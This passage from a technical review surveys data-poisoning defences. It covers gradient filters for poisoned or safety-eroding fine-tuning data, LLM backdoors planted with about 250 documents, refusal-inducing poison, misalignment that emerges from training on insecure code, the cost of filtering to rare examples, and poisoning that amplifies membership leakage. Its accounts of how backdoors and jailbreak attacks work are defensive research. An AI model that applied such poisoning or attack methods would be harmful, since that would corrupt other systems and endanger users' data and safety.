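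GradSentry did much better, keeping 97.17% of the examples on average, but it kept only 89.36% on WebQA. It removed about 360 clean examples there, more than the 340 that would be poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate. The entropy scores of clean examples are more spread out in WebQA than in the other datasets and overlap with those of poisoned examples.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of poison from 1% to 90%. GradSentry's recall stayed at 100%, but its average F1 was 98.8% when more than half of the data was poisoned and 82.4% when 5% or less was. This difference would be expected if its false positive rate is fairly constant. If it flags 9% of the clean examples in WebQA and 1% of the data is poisoned, it removes about 300 clean examples along with 34 poisoned ones. The clustering filters failed when most of the data was poisoned, with an average F1 of 50% or less, because the smaller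 cluster was then the clean one.

### Comparing gradients with known unsafe responses

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) addresses how fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safety training, even when every example looks harmless. This problem involves no attacker, trigger or fixed output. In earlier work by He and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen for their gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

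Such examples need not be outliers, so a filter that looks for unusual gradients may miss them. Reddy and colleagues instead collect responses that they know to be unsafe and look for training examples whose gradients point in the same direction. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, has four steps:

1. Run each example through a small language model and compute gradients only for its last four blocks of layers.
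2. Compress the gradient of each weight matrix to a 32 × 32 matrix with fixed random projections, which roughly preserve the similarity between gradients.
3. Approximate this matrix by a single outer product uvᵀ, so that two vectors of 32 numbers replace 1,024 entries.
4. Score a training example against an unsafe response by computing (u · u′)(v · v′) for each weight matrix and adding up the results.

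The product in step 4 equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two compressed matrices. For example, if u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8), u′ = (0.8, 0.6) and v′ = (1, 0), the product is 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48. The first matrix has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), the second has rows (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0), and the sum of their entry-by-entry products is also 0.48.

Using only the last four blocks cut the time by about 92% compared with using all of them. Using two blocks gave noticeably worse scores, and using six or eight gave scores only slightly better than four.

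The saving in memory is also large. A block of this kind usually has seven weight matrices, so four blocks give about 1,800 numbers per example. For the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular open dataset for fine-tuning, these numbers take up less than seven gigabytes, about as much as three uncompressed gradients of the 0.6-billion-parameter model that Reddy and colleagues used. Computing these numbers for the whole dataset took an hour on eight H100 processors.

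### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues compared every example in Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They grouped the unsafe responses into clusters, scored each training example against its nearest cluster and removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

They tested the fine-tuned models' safety with GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model complied with. It measures resistance to manipulation by a user, not to poisoned training data. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. In the judge column, another language model read the examples and removed the 20% it rated least safe.

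| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues summarise the result as a relative reduction of up to 22%. For Qwen, the rate fell from 47.67% to 37.00%, a drop of 10.67 percentage points, or 22% of the original rate. The relative reduction was 20% for the small Llama model and 14% for Olmo. It was 40% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but that was a drop of fewer than five points, and removing random examples lowered the rate by two points.

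The filter also helped against ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several conversation turns, but only by three to seven points. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and medicine mostly stayed close to those of the models trained on all the data.

The improvement depends on how much data the filter removes. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG success rate fell steadily from 38% to 30% as the removed share rose to 20%, but it was 39% when the filter removed 40% of the data, probably because the filter was then removing examples that protect the model. Even at 20%, it removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 used for safety training. One removed example is a refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. A refusal follows the same kind of request as an unsafe answer, which may make their gradients similar. A developer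 would have to train several models and attack each one to find the right share.

It is also unclear what the removed examples have in common. In one mathematics dataset, the removed examples contained error messages from failed programs 1.7 times as often as those kept. Simple programming tasks were also more common among the removed examples. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that they cause the loss of safety.

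### Tracing harmful behaviour to insecure code

In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can link harmful behaviour to training data that looks nothing like it. Betley and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from two such models and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 secure but otherwise similar ones.

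The reported metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was a strong 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but only a little better than guessing, at 0.604, for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the AUCs of the same two models were 0.552 and 0.431. The connection therefore appears only once the model has learned the harmful behaviour, which makes the method more useful for diagnosing problems after training than for filtering data beforehand. The method also doesn't transfer reliably between models. When the Qwen model processed harmful answers written by the Mistral model, the AUC dropped to 0.247, so the secure examples usually scored higher than the insecure ones.

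SimpleLoRIF needs examples of the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. These are easy to get for general safety, but a developer won't have examples of a backdoor they don't know about. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining their fast gradients with existing poison detectors, including Yang and colleagues' method, but have not tried it.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) looks for training examples that have an unusually strong influence on a text summarisation model, assuming that any effective poisoned example must have one. It then reverses their effect by training on them in the opposite direction. The assumption is reasonable for an attack that relies on a few powerful examples, but less safe when many weak ones work together, a case that clipping could not handle either.

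### Poison with an ordinary loss

Wan and colleagues proposed filtering by loss instead, removing the highest-loss examples during fine-tuning. Loss proved an unreliable signal on images, and there is now a clear case of it failing for language models too.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught the model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic. They then removed the half of the data with the highest loss. This discarded half of the clean examples but only 48% of the poisoned ones, about what random removal would have achieved, so the share of poison rose slightly, from 1% to 1.04%.

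Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that the loss was unremarkable because safety training had already taught the model to refuse. The poisoned examples only apply a familiar response to a new subject, which is easier to learn than a new kind of answer. The tests of GraCeFul and GradSentry described here did not include this kind of poison. They used a malicious link, which is very different from a familiar response.

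### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of poisoned data is the wrong measure for backdoors in language models. Researchers usually report the amount of poison as a percentage, and how well a filter appears to work depends on the percentage they choose.

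Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

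Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and differed little between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones.

In another experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were packed into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, spreading the poisoned examples thinly across batches reduces the number the attacker needs and also makes each batch look normal.

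The finding comes from tests of simple backdoors in models with at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

When the number of poisoned examples stays constant, their share shrinks as the dataset grows. GradSentry's tests covered shares from 1% to 90% in datasets of at most 5,000 examples. The table shows how many clean examples a filter would remove from larger datasets with 250 poisoned examples, assuming that it still finds all 250. It uses the lowest and highest false positive rates from GradSentry's test on clean data, 0.06% and 10.64%. The number of pretraining documents is based on an assumed 260 billion tokens and 1,680 tokens per document, the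 average length of the poisoned ones.

| Dataset | Examples | Share poisoned | Clean examples removed at 0.06% | Clean examples removed at 10.64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning set | 5,000 | 5% | 3 | 505 |
| Set the size of Tulu 3 | 939,343 | 0.027% | 563 | 99,900 |
| Pretraining of a 13B model | 155 million | 0.00016% | 93,000 | 16.5 million |

At the lower rate, hardly any of the removed pretraining documents would be poisoned. Losing the clean ones would do little harm, since a developer could easily spare 93,000 of 155 million documents unless they were the only ones on some subject.

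Recall is the bigger concern because GradSentry sets its threshold at the valley between two peaks in the score distribution, and 250 scores among 155 million would not form a visible peak. It would have to use its fixed threshold, which suits only some models and datasets. GraCeFul has a worse version of this problem, since the smaller of its two clusters would almost certainly consist of unusual clean documents.

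A filter only has to remove enough of the poison for the attack to fail. If an attack works with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, removing 60% of the 250 would stop it. But an attacker who can place 250 documents on the web can perhaps place 2,500, and the filter would then have to remove 96% of them.

### Gradient filters in pretraining

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of a gradient filter against poisoned pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues list pretraining among the uses of GradSentry that still need investigation. Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned examples and mention filtering before training as one place to start.

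Computation may be a smaller obstacle than finding something to compare the gradients with, at least for models of moderate size. Reddy and colleagues needed about 31 milliseconds of processor time per example. At that speed, scoring 155 million documents would take about a week on eight H100 processors, or longer if the documents are longer than those in Tulu 3. The comparison is harder because GradSentry's explanation for the difference in entropy assumes a model that already knows the clean patterns, and no such model exists at the start of pretraining. A developer could use an older or smaller model, as Reddy and colleagues did, but nobody has shown that its gradients reveal poison in general web text, which is far more varied than a set of short questions and answers.

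Pretraining data pass through other filters, which look at the text itself. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much of the content an attacker places on web pages survives crawling, text extraction and filtering. Earlier studies concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining dataset. The share of an attacker's documents that gets through these filters determines how many the attacker has to publish to get 250 into the dataset.

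## What happens to legitimate rare examples

All the filters described so far remove or weaken some clean examples. Legitimate rare examples are more likely to be among them, because filters mostly look for examples that differ from the rest.

In a set of animal photographs, the label "bird" might cover thousands of gulls and pigeons but only one kiwi, which has shaggy feathers and no visible wings. EPIC deletes isolated examples, so it might delete the kiwi, which has few neighbours among the other birds. TopoFilter, one of the methods compared in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026), also assumes that clean examples form dense clusters.

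The kiwi's loss also stays high for longer, because a network learns pigeons before it learns kiwis. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) explains that many filters for wrong labels treat low-loss examples as clean, since neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. These filters can therefore mistake a correctly labelled kiwi for a mislabelled example.

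A high loss usually means a large gradient, and the kiwi's gradient points in an unusual direction because the model needs features for it that no other bird requires. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) measured gradient sizes on handwritten digits. Early in training, the average gradient of a class with 500 images had a norm of 12, compared with less than 3 for classes with about 6,000.

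A correctly labelled rare example can look more suspicious than a mislabelled one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) corrupted 20% of the labels in a set of skin images. In two of the smaller classes, correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled ones. One selection method in the paper kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class.

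### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model often has to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible. He defines the memorisation of example i as

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i after training on all the data) − Pr(correct on i after training without i)

A score near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it trained on that very example.

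Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as species of bird seen from different angles. He assumes the learner doesn't know in advance how common each subpopulation is and can't predict its label well without seeing an example of it. In a long-tailed distribution, rare subpopulations together make up a large share of the data, so many of them appear only once in the training set.

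Suppose a model trains on 1,000 bird photographs. Common species make up 78% of all bird photographs, and the table describes the rest. Suppose also that the model recognises a species in the table if, and only if, it has memorised at least one photograph of it.

| Kind of species | Number of species | Share of photographs per species | Species expected to appear exactly once | Accuracy gained by memorising these |
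|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 200 | 0.1% | 74 | 7.4 points |
| Very rare | 2,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.02 points |

Memorising the 20 photographs of very rare species is almost useless, because those species will hardly ever appear again. But a filter can't tell these photographs from the other 74, since each of the 94 is the only one of its species. Rejecting all 94 would lower accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. Another 37 uncommon species would appear twice, and rejecting those pairs as well would lower accuracy by a further 3.7 points.

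Feldman's theorem shows that a model's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least the number of single examples it fails to fit, multiplied by the average frequency of the subpopulations they come from. In the bird example, this average is about 0.08%. He also calculates a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a model that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 points above the best possible error, which is about 15% with ten classes.

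The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a lone example's label is more likely to be right than any other label, the model should memorise it, even though some such labels will be wrong. This doesn't apply to a pigeon labelled "dog", because the other pigeons in the data show what the label should be. A filter can therefore reject wrong labels with little harm to the model where the data contains many similar examples.

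How much this matters in practice depends on the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples may help more than Feldman's theory suggests, because a model can combine what it has memorised from different ones. Feldman's theory concerns only whether a learner can tell how common a subpopulation is, so it doesn't rule out recognising poison by some other sign, such as a trigger.

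### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Measuring memorisation directly means retraining many times without each example, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images. They instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, and 2,000 networks on ImageNet. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 networks had therefore trained on any given image, and about 1,200 had not. If 95% of the first group labelled the image correctly but only 20% of the second did, the image's memorisation score would be 0.75.

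On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorised images include mislabelled ones and outliers that don't improve accuracy.

The effect was much clearer for the most influential training images. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Most of these test images (774) were paired with only one training image.

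Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a fairly small drop.

Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the dataset. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, though more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links. MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, had only 35 pairs. Losing rare examples therefore does little harm when the data are simple and plentiful.

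Most of the memorisation happened below the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang trained only a new last layer on top of a network that had already seen all the data, just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. This may help explain why EPIC reduced accuracy when the network was trained from scratch but not when only its last layer was trained.

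### Why most flagged examples are clean

A hypothetical dataset of one million examples includes 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for the attack to work in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A filter that found all 250 but had GradSentry's average false positive rate of 2.83% would also flag about 28,290 clean examples, so only 0.9% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.025%.

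An average false positive rate of 2.83% could also hide a serious loss for one group. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the examples. If the filter flagged half of the dialect's examples and 2.35% of everything else, the average would still be 2.83%.

### Which groups lose most

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy much more on a rare class than on a common one. They reduced the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. A model trained without DP-SGD classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy was still 98% on the 2s but fell to 77% on the 8s. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model had to learn the digit from a few gradients that clipping shortened and noise obscured.

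Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%. So a defender who clips gradients only to resist poisoning would expect to lose closer to 4 points of accuracy than 20, at least on a task this easy.

The gradient norms show how the problem can sustain itself. In ordinary training, the gap between the classes' average norms soon closed, and all were below 1 after ten epochs. With clipping and noise, the average norm for the 8s reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs, compared with 11 for the well-represented classes. The rare class's gradients stayed unusual because the model never learned that class properly, so a filter that selects examples by their gradients would probably keep flagging the 8s.

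The same pattern appeared in more realistic data. A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces when it was trained with DP-SGD. A tweet classifier lost more on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. (To make the tweet task easier, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added an emoji that revealed the answer to about 90% of the tweets.) In a set of wildlife photographs, a model trained with DP-SGD still classified reptiles well even though they were fairly rare, so group size was not the only factor.

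Several recent studies found that filters that don't use gradients remove a larger share of some groups' data than of others'. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters that developers use to select web text by language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. The researchers also found that a list of blocked words removed about 8% of all documents from C4, a large web dataset, but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language.

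These figures are less certain than they look, because the classifier was often wrong. Native speakers found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of the C4 documents that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in that dialect. Many documents that it labelled as the dialect were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter may be right to remove.

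*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) reports the same problem with images of construction workers. The filter discarded people when a pose estimator had low confidence in their joint positions. By four different measures, workers who were kneeling, squatting or bending passed the filter at 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate of others. A robot on a building site needs to detect these workers, and a box around a kneeling person is useful training data even if the estimated joints are not.

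They excluded a fifth measure, based on the filter's own pose labels, because the uncertain joints that caused a rejection could also produce a wrong pose label. When they added similar errors to reliable poses, about as many appeared to be kneeling or bending as in the rejected images. They have not yet checked the rejected images by hand.

The clearest evidence among the poison filters comes from BaDLoss, which rejected a larger share of clean images from small traffic-sign classes than from large ones.

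Filtering can still be worthwhile on average. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German language models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered dataset than from one pass over a larger, less filtered one. But average scores can rise even while performance on a rare dialect or subject falls.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports the opposite result, that removing suspicious records never improved the model. Removing the 7,598 apps that all three detectors flagged lowered the AUC of about 0.79 by 0.0003, and removing 264,694 apps, nearly a third of the data, lowered it by 0.0232. The test data also contained label errors, which may have hidden some of the benefit of removing records.

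### Ways to spare rare examples

A developer can reduce these losses in several ways. The table lists methods of each kind that researchers have tested against poisoning.

| Remedy | Tested against poisoning |
|---|---|
| Reduce an example's influence instead of rejecting it | Clipping, including DP-SGD |
| Judge each example within its own class | EPIC, AGPD |
| Observe an example over several epochs before deciding | EPIC, BaDLoss |
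| Have people review flagged examples | No test in the studies discussed here |
| Look for signs of an attack instead of rarity | GradSentry |

Most of these tests measured attack success and average accuracy. Of these filters, only BaDLoss had tests that compared rejection rates in small and large classes.

If an example's influence is reduced, the model may still learn it. A kiwi given a tenth of its normal weight still affects the model in every epoch. Once the model has learned the kiwi, the kiwi's gradient shrinks and it no longer looks unusual. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a report on speech recognition for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, recommends keeping difficult but valid recordings with a suitable weight, and warns that heavy filtering can erase dialects and rare terms. This is advice, not a tested result.

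Poisoned examples would also keep some influence. If weight and number were interchangeable, 250 poisoned documents at a tenth of their weight would have the same effect as 25 at full weight, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. But it's unclear whether they are interchangeable, and an attacker could add more documents to make up for the lower weight.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that DP-SGD's privacy bound doesn't hold for examples with increased weight, so it is hard to combine DP-SGD with giving rare groups extra weight to compensate. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) looks for other ways to prevent the unequal loss of accuracy.

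Setting a separate threshold for each class protects small classes. Suppose one class has 5,000 examples and another has 100, and all 100 have high losses. A filter that removes the 2% of examples with the highest loss would remove 102, which could include the entire small class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class might disappear from a filtered dataset. Applying the same percentage within each class would remove 100 examples from the large class and 2 from the small one.

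*RCAP* (2026) accounts for the difficulty of each class when pruning data to speed up training. It criticises earlier pruning methods for overlooking accuracy on the worst-performing group. Even in CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, the cat and dog classes have higher losses than the others.

*Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) measures how well an example aligns with every class and keeps it if its labeled class scores highest, so no threshold is needed. A kiwi that scores only 0.3 for "bird" would stay in the data if it scored 0.2 or less for every other class. The method targets wrong labels, and a poisoned image could pass this test if the model already associated its trigger with the attacker's label.

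Class labels don't identify the subpopulations within a class. EPIC already compares examples only within their class, yet it reduced accuracy when networks were trained from scratch. A generous limit for small classes might also make it easier for an attacker to hide poison in them.

Delaying filtering helps when a rare example takes only a few more epochs to learn. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ordinary training run, the gap in gradient norms between common and rare digits closed within ten epochs. *Step-E* (2025) drops no examples during a warm-up period, then gradually increases the share it drops. Another method in the remote-sensing comparison averages an example's margin over all epochs, where the margin is the score of its given label minus the highest other score. This average tends to be high for clean examples and low or negative for mislabelled ones.

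Both methods target wrong labels, which a model tends to learn late. Backdoors are harder to filter because a model can learn some of them early, in which case delaying the filter can make the poison look normal too.

Human reviewers could restore clean examples that a filter has flagged, but in the illustration above, checking all 28,540 flagged examples for one minute each would take about 476 hours. Reviewers would also miss some poisons, since the changes made by Gradient Matching are too slight to notice. The Kenyan-language report proposes that native speakers review recordings whose validity is uncertain, a task better suited to people.

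Reviewers can also check which groups a filter removes. The dialect that lost half its examples would make up about 17.5% of the flagged data, compared with 1% of the whole dataset. A random sample of 200 flagged examples would therefore contain about 35 in the dialect instead of 2. Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking samples from both the accepted and the rejected data, which would also show whether the labels used in the audit are reliable.

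The remaining approach is to look for something more specific than rarity. GradSentry scores the entropy of each example's gradient, so a clean example doesn't need similar examples nearby to pass. Zhao and colleagues take GradSentry's low average false positive rate as evidence that it doesn't simply remove atypical examples, but that average doesn't show whether the clean examples it removed were mostly rare.

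SimpleLoRIF, which looks for gradients that resemble those of known unsafe responses, should also keep clean examples about obscure subjects. But it makes other mistakes, such as removing useful refusals, and its tests didn't include deliberately poisoned data.

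## How unusual gradients and poisoned data increase membership leakage

An unusual gradient can lead a filter to reject an example, and it can also reveal that the example was in the training data. The gradient changes the model in a way that other examples' gradients don't, so someone who knows the example can look for that change. Attackers can also add poisoned data that makes another person's ordinary example unusual, and therefore easier to detect.

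### What one update reveals

An attacker who knows a batch's average gradient can test whether a particular example was in the batch. Participants in federated learning may receive such averages directly. With plain gradient descent, anyone who has the parameters from before and after a step can compute the average by dividing the change by the learning rate.

Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, derived a statistically optimal test for large batches. It works as follows:

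1. Compute the gradients of many examples from the same source as the training data, and estimate their mean and how much they vary in each direction.
2. Compute the gradient of the candidate example.
3. Measure the distance between the candidate's gradient and the batch average, in standard deviations, so that differences count for more in directions where gradients vary little.
4. Compare this distance with what would be expected if the candidate were not in the batch. A member pulls the average towards its own gradient, so a short distance suggests membership.

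Suppose gradients have one coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the batch contains 100 examples. The batch average has a standard deviation of 0.1. A member with a gradient of 1 shifts the average by 0.01, which is a tenth of that standard deviation and practically undetectable. A member with a gradient of 10 shifts it by 0.1, a full standard deviation. Small shifts also add up across coordinates. If a member's gradient deviates by 1 in each of 100 independent coordinates, the combined shift is again a full standard deviation.

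Leemann and colleagues measure how unusual a gradient is by its susceptibility, K. This is the squared length of the gradient's deviation from the mean, with each direction measured in standard deviations. In a model with d parameters, K is typically about d. A longer gradient can have a smaller K. If gradients have a mean of zero and standard deviations of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, (10, 0) has a K of 1, while the shorter (0, 1) has a K of 100.

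For a batch of n examples and no added noise, the attacker's ability to recognise a member is approximately

μ = (d + (2n − 1)K) / (n · √(2d + 4nK))

Here μ is the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one for members and one for non-members. When n is large and K is at least about d, μ is close to √(K/n). The table uses d = 650, the number of parameters Leemann and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 when they replaced only the last layer of a network.

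| Batch size n | Susceptibility K | μ | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 | 2.54 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 650 | 0.81 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 1.14 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 6,500 | 2.55 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 650 | 0.25 | 0.2% |

An example with ten times the typical K in a batch of 1,000 is as exposed as a typical example in a batch of 100. The number of parameters matters mainly because K tends to grow with it.

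For a network with 86.6 million parameters and a batch of 1,000, μ would be almost 300, which would make membership obvious. But the attacker would need to know how all the parameters' gradients vary together, which would take a table with more than seven quadrillion entries. In Leemann and colleagues' experiments, the attack matched the theory on simulated gradients whose distribution they knew but was weaker on real gradients whose distribution they had to estimate.

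Observing five steps instead of one barely helped the attacker, because successive updates were too similar to add much information. Over a whole training run, the attacker also doesn't know which batches contained the candidate. With 50,000 examples, batches of 1,000 and μ = 0.81 per step, Leemann and colleagues' approximation gives a total μ of about 0.54 after ten passes through the data and 1.7 after a hundred.

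If training clips gradients at C and adds noise of standard deviation τ to each coordinate of the average, the n in the formula becomes n + τ²n²/C². Without noise, C disappears from the formula, so clipping reduces leakage only if it makes the candidate's gradient less unusual compared with the others.

### Poison that exposes an ordinary example

Leemann and colleagues assume the attacker can't tamper with the training data. *Truth Serum* studies an attacker who can add data once, before training, and later queries the finished model.

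Such an attacker wants a model trained with the target example to behave as differently as possible from one trained without it. The researchers therefore added copies of the target with a wrong label. A model trained without the real target learns the wrong label, but when the real target is present, its correct label works against the poison and the model's confidence in the correct label is noticeably higher. Adding correctly labeled copies would not help, because the model would then learn the target in both cases.

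They tested this on 250 random CIFAR-10 images, with models trained on random halves of the dataset. The last row of the table describes a different attack, in which two parties pool their data and one mislabels its entire half to expose the other's examples.

| Examples under attack | Amount of poison | True positive rate without poison (%) | With poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 1 per target | 7 | 12 |
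| Random images | 8 per target | 7 | 59 |
| The 5% hardest to identify | 4 per target | 0.1 | 43 |
| All of the other party's images | half the training data | 9 | 16 |

All rates are at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Eight images are about 0.03% of the training data. The researchers attacked all 250 targets at once, so the training data contained up to 4,000 mislabelled images, and the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. Leakage did not change for images that were not targets.

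Poisoning increased leakage most for the images that had been safest. The attack already had a true positive rate of 73% on the 5% of images that were easiest to identify, and poisoning barely changed it. Many of the images at risk without poisoning are outliers, such as a bird that CIFAR-10 mislabels as a cat, and adding a few poisoned copies of a typical image makes it an outlier too.

For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the correct label was between 99.99% and 100% when the picture was in the training data, and between 99.98% and 100% when it was not. With 16 poisoned copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the picture was in the training data, and between 0% and 2.4% when it was not. An attacker who sees a confidence above 2.4% can therefore be fairly sure that the picture was in the training data.

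These numbers also indicate how large the gradient is, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct label's score has magnitude 1 minus the confidence. Without poison, this is at most 0.0001 for the ship by the end of training, so the ship hardly affects the model any more. It is at least 0.7 with poison, which means the ship still has a large effect on the model whenever it appears in a batch.

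Poisoning can also help an attacker extract secrets from the training data. The researchers hid six-digit secrets in the training text of small GPT-2 models. Adding 64 poisoned passages cut the median number of guesses an attacker needed to find a secret from 9,018 to 230. This attacker could also influence the text that came before the secret. *Chameleon* (2023) shows that poisoning can increase membership leakage even when the model reveals only its predicted label.

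### Exposing a whole class

In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to expose the membership of every training example in a chosen class, without knowing the examples in advance. Their models combined a fixed pretrained network with a newly trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, the researchers added 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones.

One version of the attack poisoned the training data with pictures of the chosen class that had wrong labels. The other used correctly labeled images with pixels changed slightly so that the pretrained network represented them like members of the chosen class. In both cases, the classifier could no longer rely on the general features of the class, so it had to learn details of individual images.

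Chen and colleagues measured leakage mainly by the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Averaged over five networks, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.91 when the poison had wrong labels and to 0.85 when it had correct ones. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% rose much less, from 1.2% to 5.1% with wrong labels and 2.1% with correct ones. The attack therefore became much better at ranking members above non-members, but could identify few members with confidence. Chen and colleagues mostly used a simple membership attack, and report that poison also helped a stronger one.

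A smaller amount of poison, 100 wrongly labelled images or 1% of the clean total, still raised the AUC for one network from 0.60 to 0.71. The attack was much less effective when the attacker took the images from another dataset. When the developer also fine-tuned the pretrained network, correctly labelled poison had almost no effect, but wrongly labelled poison remained very effective.

### Tested countermeasures

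Chen and colleagues tested three ways of limiting leakage on CIFAR-10. Early stopping ended training when the loss on held-out data had not improved for three epochs. Regularisation added a penalty on large parameters. DP-SGD used a clipping norm of 1 and gave an ε of about 3. The table shows their results averaged over the five networks.

| Countermeasure | AUC, no poison | AUC, wrong labels | AUC, correct labels | Accuracy, no poison (%) | Accuracy, correctly labelled poison (%) |
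|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 79.0 | 76.8 |
| Early stopping | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 71.6 | 78.7 |
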